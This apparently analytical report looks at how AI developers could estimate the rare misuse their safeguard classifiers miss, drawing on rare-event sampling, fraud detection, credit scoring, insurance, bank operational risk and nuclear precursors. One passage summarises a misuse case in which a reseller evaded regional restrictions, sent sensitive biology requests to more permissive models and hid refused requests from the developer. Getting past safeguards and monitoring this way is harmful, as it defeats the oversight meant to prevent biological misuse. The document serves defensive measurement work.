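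They also prove a limit on how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, which holds even if the developer stops the run early. At 95% confidence, and if the stages don't overestimate on average, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would then mean that the true probability is at least 1 in 200,000. To show that a safeguard is good enough, a developer needs an upper limit on the true probability, which this result doesn't provide.

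### Sampling answers, endings and internal activity

Three other methods from 2026 also work in stages but sample different things.

| Method | What it samples | What it needs | Rarest events tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Partly written answers to one prompt | A score for partial answers and, for the best results, the model's internal activity | About 1 in 80,000 |
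| Activation-space splitting (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*) | Points in the model's internal activity | Full access to the model | 1 in a billion |
| Trajectory sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Complete answers with rewritten endings | A graded score and the ability to restart an answer midway | Far beyond the reach of 4.2 million plain samples |

Weighted Ensemble pauses the model at several points while it writes a batch of answers. It groups similar partial answers and gives each group about the same number of continuations, whatever the group's probability. Suppose ten partial answers out of 1,000 look unusually likely to end in a failure, and together they carry 1% of the probability. The method might turn them into 100, each with a weight of 0.01%, and drop some ordinary ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is correct on average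 however the developer forms the groups.

Poorly chosen groups make the method inefficient. When a small model wrote toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, grouping by toxicity score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling. The first few words of a story are a poor predictor of whether it will turn toxic. Grouping by the model's internal activity at first and by the score later raised efficiency to 2.16 times that of plain sampling, the best of the reported versions. Estimates from single runs were still very noisy, varying by more than the probability itself.

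Liu and colleagues tested their method on harmful questions to larger models, where the probabilities they estimated were as high as 3.8%. In three categories for Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates from the better version of their method differed by 14% to 26% from estimates based on much larger plain samples. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling was off by 31% to 129% with the same number of samples.

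The method has its clearest advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as failures, and reused the old samples. The versions that used internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value, while two methods based on proposals gave estimates about 60% too low. Their proposals had concentrated on the original failures and rarely produced the newly included ones. Developers often revise what they prohibit, so reusing earlier samples would save them work.

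Activation-space splitting works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of on text. Like Wu and Hilton's methods, it estimates how often random input produces a particular token. Its score is the gap between that token and the most likely alternative. Small edits to text can change the score abruptly, but activations vary smoothly, so the method can move towards the failure in small steps. It fits a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce and uses that distribution's slope to keep each step plausible. The activations it finds may still not correspond to any real text, and errors in the fitted distribution carry over into the estimate.

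The tests used Wu and Hilton's three small models and covered the same range of probabilities. Common measures of error treat an estimate of zero, which some of Wu and Hilton's methods often gave, as infinitely wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a penalty that stays finite. If μ is the true probability and x is the estimate, then

penalty = integral from μ to x of (t − μ) / (t + ε)^α dt

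The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. An estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high when α = 1.5, and nearly five times as much when α = 2.

The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, activation-space splitting did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more, it did worse than Wu and Hilton's method of recombining records of internal activity, which tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to avoid false reassurance might therefore prefer the less accurate method. The comparison is uncertain for the rarest events, because an event with a true probability of 1 in a billion occurred only about four times in the reference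 sample of 4.3 billion.

Dorman and colleagues start from a complete answer, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the new version based on its score. They increase the preference for extreme scores in ten steps, then combine all the samples using weights that undo this preference. They tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, with hard-to-read text standing in for failures. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, the method reached parts of the distribution orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did.

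Plain sampling could not confirm those estimates. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by about 100%, so Dorman and colleagues trust only their order of magnitude. Some runs also got stuck on nonsense, including a story that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

### What vehicle testers know about traffic

Automated vehicles have a similar problem, since it would take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary road testing to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations for the vehicle under test more often than real drivers would. They tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated traffic. The method made evaluation 1,000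 to 100,000 times as efficient, and its estimates remain correct on average.

Most moments of a drive carry almost no risk, so a simulator that learns from all of them learns very slowly. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the researchers used only safety-critical data to train the networks that choose manoeuvres. This approach is closer to importance sampling than to subset simulation, but it too concentrates effort on the few steps that lead to a failure.

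To correct the results, the researchers need to know how real drivers behave. Suppose a real driver in a certain position cuts in front of another car once in 10,000 times, and the simulator makes this happen once in ten. A crash that follows then counts as one thousandth of a crash. The real-world rate has to come from observation, and Feng and colleagues built their simulated traffic from data on natural driving. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, from a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, describes sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record the type, speed and direction of every road user.

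Nobody has comparable records of attacks on AI systems, so a developer can't weight simulated jailbreaks this way. Traffic data also stays useful for longer, because most drivers aren't trying to make automated cars crash and don't all adopt a manoeuvre once somebody finds that it works. Attackers may all switch to a jailbreak once it is published, so even a good record of last year's attacks could give the wrong weights for this year's.

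## How fraud detection estimates what it missed

Fraudsters hide and change their methods, as attackers on AI systems do, but fraud is common enough that investigators have thousands of known examples, far more than AI developers have of attacks. Investigators still learn the truth mainly about the cases they flagged, so they have developed several ways to estimate what they missed among the rest.

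### Selective labels and delayed labels

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a card company looks for fraud. Software refuses some payments and ranks the others by risk. Investigators then phone the holders of the highest-ranked cards and record whether each payment was genuine. The researchers had data on more than 75 million online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The larger of their two data sets had roughly 350 fraudulent payments among 180,000 a day. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

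The investigators' findings are selective labels. A label records whether a payment was fraudulent, and it is selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a decision system then come from the system that people want to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias. If doctors order a biopsy only for patients with a positive scan, every cancer they confirm will have had a positive scan, so the scan will appear to miss no cancers.

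Other labels arrive late because cardholders may take weeks to notice and dispute payments they don't recognise. After a set period, perhaps a month, the company treats every undisputed payment as genuine. If both the software and the cardholder miss a fraud, the company therefore records it as genuine, so the 0.2% includes only known frauds.

Suppose investigators check 100 flagged cards and find fraud on 40. They know the same day that 40% of their alerts were right. To know what share of the day's fraud they caught, they need the total number of defrauded cards, which they can count only after cardholders dispute the charges. If the total turns out to be 50, they caught 80%.

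An AI developer can count the 40 but never gets the 50, because nobody disputes a harmful answer.

Reweighting the investigators' findings doesn't solve the problem. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues weighted each checked payment inversely to its chance of being checked, as in importance sampling. The resulting classifier was worse at picking out fraud, because the payments that looked most like fraud were the most likely to be checked and so got the smallest weights. The correction worked when the researchers chose payments at random from those above €500, because that choice did not depend on whether a payment was fraudulent.

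### What lenders can infer about rejected applicants

A bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Reject inference is a family of methods that assign likely outcomes to those applicants, so the bank can include them when it builds or tests its scoring model.

Suppose a bank accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them default. If it had accepted everyone, the overall default rate could have been anywhere from 3%, if all 400 rejected applicants had repaid, to 43%, if none had. The rate would be 7% if rejected applicants defaulted at twice the rate of accepted ones, and 11% if they defaulted at four times the rate. The bank can't tell from its records which figure is right, because it never lent to the rejected applicants.

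Whether such an assumption is reasonable depends on why the bank rejected people. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) distinguishes rejections that depend only on recorded attributes from those that also depend on something the records don't explain. If only recorded attributes mattered, accepted applicants with similar attributes, if there are any, can stand in for rejected ones. They are poor stand-ins if something else mattered too, such as a court judgment that a loan officer may have considered but the scoring model doesn't include. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that reject inference then relies entirely on expert judgement, and that nobody can test whether the resulting model is appropriate.

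Statisticians sometimes get around this with a shadow variable, a piece of information that predicts the outcome but did not affect whose outcome they observed. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) looked for one in two credit-scoring applications and found none usable. He argues that this was inevitable, because lenders use whatever predicts repayment when deciding whom to lend to. A safeguard classifier creates the same problem because it uses everything it can find in a conversation that predicts misuse. A developer would have to look outside the conversation, and account checks may already use the information available there.

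Reject inference can still improve a decision rule, even though it doesn't measure what the rule missed. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) reports that an improved version outperformed earlier ones on real lending data. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a payment system that used a stand-in for the unknown outcomes of blocked payments when choosing which kinds to release. The stand-in led to the same choice as the true outcomes and raised the share of fraud caught by 12.3 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for the true outcomes. But the paper cautions that this doesn't reveal which individual blocked payments were fraudulent.

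The bank in the example could learn more by lending to 40 of the 400 rejected applicants, chosen at random. If 8 of them defaulted, the best estimate would be 80 defaults among all 400 and an overall default rate of 11%. That estimate would rest on observed outcomes, but the bank would lose money on the bad loans.

### Random release

The payments company Stripe has used random release to evaluate its fraud model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, Manapat explains why the company needed it. Stripe's model scored each payment, and the company blocked those that scored above 50. Manapat says a new model trained the same way a year later did much worse, mainly because of the old model's blocking rather than because fraudsters had adapted. Blocked payments had no outcomes, so the new model could not learn from much of the fraud.

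With random release, the company lets through 5% of the payments it would have blocked and waits to see which turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that the company would have blocked, so its outcome gets a weight of 20. Manapat illustrates the calculation with a million invented payments.

| Score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Frauds observed | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
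| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

The model would have caught an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, so its detection rate is 89%.

Releasing payments at the same rate regardless of score wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore released more payments near the threshold and very few at the top, and weighted each by one divided by its chance of release. Large weights can make the estimates unstable. If the company releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one released has a weight of 10,000. Stripe's 90-day averages jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. The calculation also assumes that events are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to release or block the whole payment session.

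Randomly letting through payments that the model would block costs money, and Manapat imagines a risk team that accepts $10,000 a month in fraud for this purpose. No comparable allowance is acceptable for help with a biological weapon. If a developer randomly let through 5% of the sessions its safeguard would block, an attacker who opened 20 such sessions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

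Random release also wouldn't show an AI developer how many attacks its safeguards missed. In Manapat's example, the figure of 80,000 caught frauds comes from the releases, but the figure of 10,000 missed frauds comes from cardholders' disputes. If cardholders had noticed only half of the missed frauds, the model would have missed 20,000 and its detection rate would be 80%. An AI developer can usually judge whether a block was correct by reading the conversation, without releasing anything, but it has no equivalent of disputes for counting missed attacks.

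Two safer versions give attackers no opening. The first exempts only harmless planted cases from blocking. The classifier still scores them, then passes them all to the slower monitors and the human reviewers. Normally these later layers see only what the classifier let through, so their labels come from a selected sample. When every layer scores every planted case, the developer learns what each layer would catch alone and how often they all miss the same case. In the second version, a new classifier scores live traffic without acting on it while the old one continues to block, and people read the conversations on which the two disagree.

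### Auditing unflagged traffic

In an audit, people read a random sample of unflagged traffic. This works well for common fraud. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* puts online payment fraud at roughly one transaction in 1,000, so 10,000 randomly chosen payments would contain about ten frauds.

Suppose an AI developer has 10 million unflagged exchanges, checks 10,000 at random and finds no attacks. By the rule of three, the share of attacks could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so the traffic could contain about 3,000 missed attacks. If there were only one attack, the audit would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it.

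A risk score can make the audit far more powerful. Suppose the developer draws all 10,000 checks from the 100,000 exchanges with the highest scores and again finds no attacks. Those 100,000 exchanges then contain at most about 30 attacks. The limit for all traffic depends on how well the score picks out missed attacks.

| Share of missed attacks in the top 1% of scores | Upper limit on missed attacks in all the traffic |
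|---|---|
| 90% | About 33 |
| 50% | About 60 |
| 10% | About 300 |
| 1% (no better than chance) | About 3,000 |

If the score is useless, the limit is the same as for a plain random sample. The developer also can't measure the share from the audit and has to estimate it from attacks known to have got through, such as a red team's. The blocking classifier's own score is a poor choice because an attack designed to fool the classifier may score lower than an ordinary biology question. A score from a model that works differently, or one based on account behaviour, is more likely to be informative.

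Audits also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits alone can't limit the current error rate. The proof compares two situations with identical records up to today. In one, all the payments that the software now approves are genuine, and in the other, all are fraudulent. No calculation based on those records can tell the two apart, so the company has to assume something about how fast fraud can change. Deng's method makes this assumption explicit:

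limit on current error rate = limit from past audits + largest assumed daily change × average age of the audits in days

One of Deng's examples simulates audits on real payment data. The audits were 15 days old on average and found fraud in 85 of 6,643 payments. The limit from the audits was 1.906%, just under the 2% that the policy allowed, so the software could approve payments automatically. The example assumed that the fraud rate had not changed since the audits, but a rise of more than about 0.006 percentage points a day would have pushed the limit above 2%.

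A company that underestimates change can approve automation when fraud is too high. Deng simulated cases where fraud had risen slightly above the permitted rate. In the worst case, a company that assumed no change wrongly approved automation 99.96% of the time. With the right allowance for change, the highest rate of wrong approval was about 4%. A company can look at how much its fraud rate moved in the past, although Deng found the available histories too sparse to set a useful allowance. AI developers have even less evidence to use, and one published jailbreak can suddenly raise the miss rate.

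Auditing also takes up time that staff could spend reviewing suspicious cases. When Deng's simulated company audited 5% of payments, staff had to review 27% of payments in total, because the company had too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23%, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, real investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, since each such check leaves a riskier payment unchecked.

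### Testing just below the line

Banks' software for detecting money laundering raises an alert when an account's activity passes a threshold. In a common audit called below-the-line testing, investigators examine a sample of only the accounts just under that threshold.

Suppose alerts start at a score of 80, and 4,000 accounts score between 70 and 80. Investigators examine 200 of these and judge 6 suspicious, or 3%. That implies an estimated 120 suspicious accounts in the whole band, with a 95% interval from about 45 to 260. If accounts just above 80 are suspicious about as often, the threshold does little to separate more suspicious accounts from less suspicious ones, and the bank has a reason to lower it.

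Reviewing accounts that score just below the threshold is a good way to set it, because the review shows what a slightly lower threshold would catch. But it provides no information about accounts that score far below the threshold, and a launderer who knows the threshold can stay well under it by splitting the money into small payments. Likewise, a developer who reads conversations just under a classifier's blocking threshold will find attacks that the classifier nearly caught, but miss those it scored as ordinary science.

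### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for attacks if two detectors search the same traffic. Suppose one detector finds 30 attacks and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all attacks, its 20 finds imply a total of 50:

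estimated total = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two detectors found 38 different attacks between them, so about 12 escaped both. The first detector's miss rate would be 40%. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the standard formula gives a 95% interval for the total number of attacks that reaches about 61.

The method assumes that being caught by one detector doesn't change an attack's chance of being caught by the other. Suppose there were 100 attacks, and 50 of them used a disguise that neither detector can recognise. If the detectors independently find 60% and 40% of the other 50, they will find 30 and 20, with 12 in common. The estimated total is then 50 (30 × 20 ÷ 12), half the true number, and the first detector's real miss rate is 70% rather than the implied 40%. The disguised attacks can't be inferred from these three counts. If the detectors instead specialise in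 different kinds of attack, few finds overlap and the estimate is too high.

Shared blind spots are likely in AI safeguards, because a developer may train its classifier and its slower monitor on the same synthetic conversations. The developer can partly correct for these blind spots by planting attacks. Suppose one detector catches 60% of the planted attacks and the other catches 40%. If the detectors were independent, 24% of the planted attacks would be caught by both. If both catch the same 32% instead, the developer can multiply the estimate of 50 by 32/24, which gives about 67. This correction assumes that the detectors overlap on real attacks as they do on planted ones, so it can't account for a disguise that nobody planted. Sources that don't involve reading the conversations, such as tips from outsiders or lists of accounts that other companies have banned, make better second detectors.

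Capture-recapture also requires the detectors to find enough attacks. If one detector finds two attacks and the other finds only one of those two, the formula gives a total of two, but a much larger total would be almost as plausible.

### Synthetic fraud

Fraud teams also create artificial examples, mainly because real fraud is too rare to train on easily. SMOTE, a widely used method, takes two similar known frauds and creates new examples that lie between them. This gives a classifier more to learn from, but the new examples are based only on frauds the company already knew about.

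Other methods generate entire data sets. The Bank Account Fraud data set (BAF), for example, contains a million synthetic account applications generated from an anonymised source. Deng predicted that automation would stop once the assumed change per period reached 10% of the permitted error rate, then tested the auditing method on BAF and three sets of real payments and blockchain transactions. Automation stopped completely in all three real data sets. In BAF, the prediction failed in all ten runs, and the software went on handling 99.2% of cases automatically.

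This shows that someone who had tuned the threshold on BAF alone would have chosen badly for the other three data sets. It doesn't show that synthetic data are misleading in general. BAF's audits had left between 71% and 91% of the permitted error rate unused, so the method could absorb a much larger change, and a real data set with equally strong evidence might have behaved the same way. Deng concludes that no single threshold suits every data set.

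The direct way to test whether training on synthetic fraud transfers to real fraud is to train one detector on each, then compare them on real cases that neither has seen. A card company can do this with its disputed payments, though the test covers only the kinds of fraud that somebody eventually noticed. An AI developer without a set of confirmed real attacks can check only whether results on one kind of synthetic attack predict results on another.

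### Five biological cases without a settled label

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows that an AI developer's records fall far short of a fraud team's. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biological work that could support weapons development. The company banned accounts in response but does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm.

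| Work | How the safeguards responded |
|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | The classifier blocked the requests |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | The work ran on older, weaker models, because classifiers block such content on stronger ones |
| Grant application on how a family of poxviruses evades immunity | Not blocked, and a leading model drafted it in about an hour |
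| Catalogue and computer design of venom molecules | Largely unblocked |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Largely unblocked |

This table can't support a miss rate of three in five, because Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, not as a random sample. The table also includes only cases that the company found, and the number it found doesn't show how many others there were.

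Anthropic also searched for more cases by examining 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. This search had a similar limitation, since it covered only activity that Anthropic had already linked to those institutions and so provides no estimate for other users.

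Some of the traffic can't be audited. The virus researchers in the first case reached Claude through a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and used a service that retains no data. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator returned within days and changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The operator also tested that requests Claude would refuse never reached Claude, so Anthropic would not see them.

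The labels are uncertain even for the cases that Anthropic found. The work on poxviruses aimed to identify genes whose removal weakens a virus. Identifying them is useful for making a vaccine and for learning which genes to keep. Researchers may also not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic's example is the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their research was basic or defensive.

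The miss rate therefore depends on what counts as an attack. If an attack requires proven intent to harm, none of the five cases qualifies and there is no rate to calculate. If an attack is work the classifiers were built to block, only the first two qualify. The classifier stopped the first, at least initially, and the second went through models with weaker safeguards. If an attack is any covert research with potential for misuse, all five qualify and the classifiers let most of them through. Yet Anthropic considers the classifier's decisions in the last two cases correct, since its purpose is to keep novices from making known weapons.

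The choice of definition would also affect capture-recapture. In the earlier example, if 10 of the 18 attacks that only the first detector found were legitimate research, the estimated total would fall from 50 to 33. Card companies seldom have this problem, because cardholders can say whether they authorised a payment.

Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users, and that it must retain some data to identify misuse. Both measures would also make it easier to estimate how much misuse goes undetected. Checking a customer's identity and institution partly settles whether their work is legitimate before it starts, and staff can re-audit stored conversations when better detectors exist. But neither measure helps with a reseller's customers whose conversations nobody keeps.

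## How insurers price losses they have hardly seen

An insurer has to price coverage for hurricanes or bombings even if its own records contain neither. Unlike an AI developer, it doesn't always need to separate the prevalence of attacks from the safeguard's miss rate, because claims depend on how many attacks succeed (the product of the two) and how much each successful attack costs. But an insurer that wants to charge less for a better safeguard has to know the miss rate, so it has to separate the two as well.

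### Frequency and severity

Insurers usually estimate how often losses happen separately from how large they are. A frequency distribution, typically the Poisson, describes the number of losses in a year, and a severity distribution describes the size of each. A computer draws a number of losses, draws a size for each and adds them up, then repeats this for perhaps a million simulated years. If the number and sizes of losses are independent, then

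average annual loss = average number of losses × average size of a loss

The insurer also needs to know how bad the worst years could be, so it can hold enough capital to pay claims. Suppose a business has two losses a year on average. The median loss is $100,000, and the logarithm of the loss size is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

| Losses per year | Spread | Average annual loss | Loss exceeded in one year in 1,000 |
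|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $1.5 million | About $74 million |
| 4 | 2 | $3.0 million | About $110 million |
| 2 | 2.5 | $4.6 million | About $380 million |

Doubling the number of losses raises the one-in-a-thousand-year figure by about half, but increasing the spread of loss sizes by a quarter makes that figure five times as large. The worst years usually contain one very large loss, so the result depends mostly on the extreme end of the severity distribution, where data are scarcest and extreme-value fits are least stable.

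An AI developer can likewise estimate how often attacks succeed separately from how much harm a success would cause. Safeguard tests provide evidence about the success rate, while biosecurity specialists should estimate the harm. A single risk score would hide which of the two estimates is weak.

### One record against many

Credibility theory is the insurer's method for deciding how much a customer's own record should count. It takes a weighted average of that record and the average for a wider class of similar customers:

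estimate = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × class average

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of years on record, and k is how many years of evidence the class average counts as. Suppose the class averages 0.1 events a year and k is 10. After five years without a loss, Z is one third, and the estimate falls only to 0.067 events a year. One loss in those five years would have raised it to 0.133. The estimate would reach 0.01 only after 90 years without a loss.

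A Bayesian calculation gives the same numbers if the prior is a gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates. The insurer can estimate k from how much its customers differ. When their true rates vary widely, the class average predicts any one customer's rate poorly, so k is small; k is large when the rates are nearly alike. In this example, a k of 10 means that the standard deviation of customers' true rates is 0.1, as large as the average.

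AI developers lack such a class. A handful of companies run safeguards against biological misuse, with different models and customers, and none has a long record. Someone could still choose k by judgement, but with the same starting rate of 0.1, five years without a loss reduce the estimate to 0.029 if k is 2 and to 0.091 if k is 50. Stating k at least shows a critic how much of the estimate came from the record and how much from judgement.

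### From simulated storms to simulated attacks

For hurricanes and earthquakes, even a large insurer's claims records are too short. Catastrophe models replace them with a simulation in four parts:

1. The event set lists thousands of possible storms, each with an annual probability.
2. The hazard part calculates the wind speed or flood depth that each storm would produce at each insured building.
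3. The vulnerability part converts this into damage, depending on how the building is constructed.
4. The financial part applies deductibles and policy limits to find what the insurer would pay.

Suppose a storm with an annual probability of 1 in 200 would damage 30% of a house worth $300,000. After a $10,000 deductible the insurer would pay $80,000, so this storm adds $400 to the expected annual cost of the policy. The insurer adds up these amounts for every storm in the set to get the total expected annual cost.

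These models became standard after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and bankrupted several insurers that had relied on a few decades of past claims. The models have made large errors since, often because they left something out. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, much of the damage came from levee failures, which the models had mostly omitted. But more than a century of storm records constrains their estimates of how often hurricanes strike, and every new storm tests their wind and damage calculations.

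Terrorism models keep the same structure. The event set pairs weapons with targets, and engineers can calculate fairly well what a bomb of a given size does to a given building. The frequencies come mainly from expert judgement, because there have been too few large attacks to estimate them from past data, and because attackers' intentions can change quickly.

Attackers also choose their targets, so they may respond to better security at one target by moving to another. Suppose 70% of attacks are aimed at one building and 30% at a second, and half the attacks on each building succeed. Guards then cut the success rate at the first building to 10%. If the attackers' choices stayed the same, the overall success rate would fall from 50% to 22%. If they all moved to the second building, it would stay at 50%. Storm models don't need to account for this, because reinforcing a roof doesn't change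 a hurricane's path. But if an AI developer improves a classifier on its public app, attackers may move to a reseller.

Too few large attacks have occurred to test the experts' frequency estimates, and insurers have been unwilling to rely on those estimates alone. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers withdrew terrorism cover or made it unaffordable, and the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer the cover, and the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. The government charges nothing in advance and can recover money through surcharges afterwards, so nobody has to calculate a fair price for its share. Britain had already set up a state-backed pool, Pool Re, in 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombings in London.

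### A one-in-a-thousand-year loss from ten years of data

Banks have tried on a much larger scale to estimate rare failures of their own controls. Such failures are part of operational risk, the risk of losing money through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events. It includes fraud, rogue trading and lawsuits. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let banks estimate this risk with their own models under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA).

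Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a bank had to hold enough capital to cover its losses in all but one year in 1,000, although it needed only five years of its own loss data. It also had to use losses from other banks, scenarios written by experts, and indicators of the quality of its controls. According to the rules, estimates based mainly on past losses could be unreliable where losses were few and the tail was heavy, so a bank could give more weight to scenarios and control indicators in such cases.

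Most banks used a frequency-severity model. Opdyke (2014) notes in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* that in practice the severity distribution determines the capital figure. A bank with ten losses a year, for example, has to estimate roughly the size of loss that only one in 10,000 exceeds, but ten years of data would contain only about 100 losses.

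In *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015) fitted a common severity distribution to one US bank's losses in a single category. Many different settings of the distribution fitted the data almost equally well, but they implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. Two of the three worked for a consultancy that advised banks, and the third consulted for a large bank, so they had some interest in criticising the rules. But the tenfold range follows mathematically from extrapolating a heavy tail. They add that a bank's own data can't show whether it has avoided rare, severe losses through skill or luck.

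Pooled loss records were supposed to make up for the data each bank lacked. The largest pool had 65 member firms and about 350,000 losses, each above €20,000. To protect its members, the pool removed almost every detail of a loss except its amount, region, business line and event type. This made it hard for a bank to show that another firm's loss was irrelevant to it. Ames and colleagues point out that the fines on banks that rigged LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, could drive how much capital another bank had to hold, even if that bank had no part in setting the benchmark.

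Banks also got little credit for their controls. US regulators feared that banks would rate their own controls too generously, and the industry had the impression that scenarios and control indicators could raise required capital but never lower it. If a bank fixed the gap in its controls that had caused a large loss, its capital requirement might still rise.

### How the experts' scenarios compared with the record

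The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) offers a rare check on expert judgement. The exercise collected 10.6 million losses from 119 banks and 9,687 scenarios from 65. The 20 largest losses made up 29.5% of the total amount lost.

At the typical bank using the AMA, the scenarios implied about 640 losses above €1 million for every trillion euros of gross income, and the bank's own records showed about 816. At other banks, the figures were 993 and 288 respectively. The AMA banks' experts came fairly close, but they could look up how often such losses had happened. The median bank had no losses of its own above €10 million to compare with the scenarios. Estimates for unauthorised trading, the most common internal-fraud scenario in banks' trading businesses, ranged from €1 million to €1.2 billion, partly because the banks differed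 in size.

Nearly all the loss records ended by March 2008, just before the worst of the financial crisis. The 10.6 million losses totalled €59.6 billion. In 2014 alone, according to Ames and colleagues, US regulators imposed $61.7 billion in fines and penalties on financial institutions, much of it for conduct related to the crisis. Many of the claims shared a cause, poor mortgage lending, but the usual models treated losses as independent.

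### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the approach

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed removing the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cites the AMA's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which had made banks' figures hard to compare and "eroded confidence" in capital ratios. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) quotes another statement from 2016, which says the AMA had also left some banks with too little capital.

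The published figures support the complaint about comparability, though not equally strongly.

| Comparison | Spread |
|---|---|
| AMA capital as a share of gross income, middle half of banks, 2008 exercise | 8.4% to 13.8% |
| The same for banks using simpler methods | 11.3% to 15.0% |
| AMA capital for each loss of €100,000 or more per year, typical bank | €12.5 million in Europe, €87 million in Japan |
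| Operational risk as a share of all risk-weighted assets, eight large US banks, 2014 | 16% to 32% |

In the first comparison, AMA capital varied only somewhat more than capital under the simpler methods, and some variation is desirable because banks differ. The gap between Europe and Japan is harder to explain by real risk. The Basel Committee attributes it to Japanese banks' limited loss experience, which means that the banks with the fewest losses held the most capital per loss. The US banks' median share of 24% was about twice that of large banks elsewhere, and Ames and colleagues think the main cause was more conservative models rather than greater risk.

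The replacement is a single formula based on a bank's financial statements and its past losses. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the proposed version and found that it responded poorly to changes in a bank's risk and that its results generally varied more between banks than those of models fitted to loss data. Removing the models therefore didn't make the underlying quantity easier to estimate. The final rules took effect in the European Union in January 2025, according to *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA*. ORX (2024), the consortium that runs the largest loss pool, found many banks adapting their old models for internal use.

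The capital requirement may have reduced losses even though the estimates behind it were poor. Europe had adopted the rule fully and the United States only in part, so Conlon, Huan and Ongena, in *Operational Risk Capital*, could compare banks that became subject to it with banks that did not. Operational losses fell at the banks that were subject to it, and the paper links this decline to better incentives for risk management. An AI developer might likewise find weak controls by writing scenarios and recording failures, even if the resulting estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year loss was unreliable.

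### Counting accidents that nearly happened

Nuclear regulators have few reactor accidents to count, so they count partial failures as well. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. A precursor is an event that would probably have led to severe damage to the reactor core if other things had also gone wrong. Analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that they would have, and an event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of how many accidents to expect:

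expected accidents = sum of the precursors' conditional probabilities

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a year of this work. Plants filed 165 event reports. Initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 turned out to be precursors. An inspection had found one more precursor.

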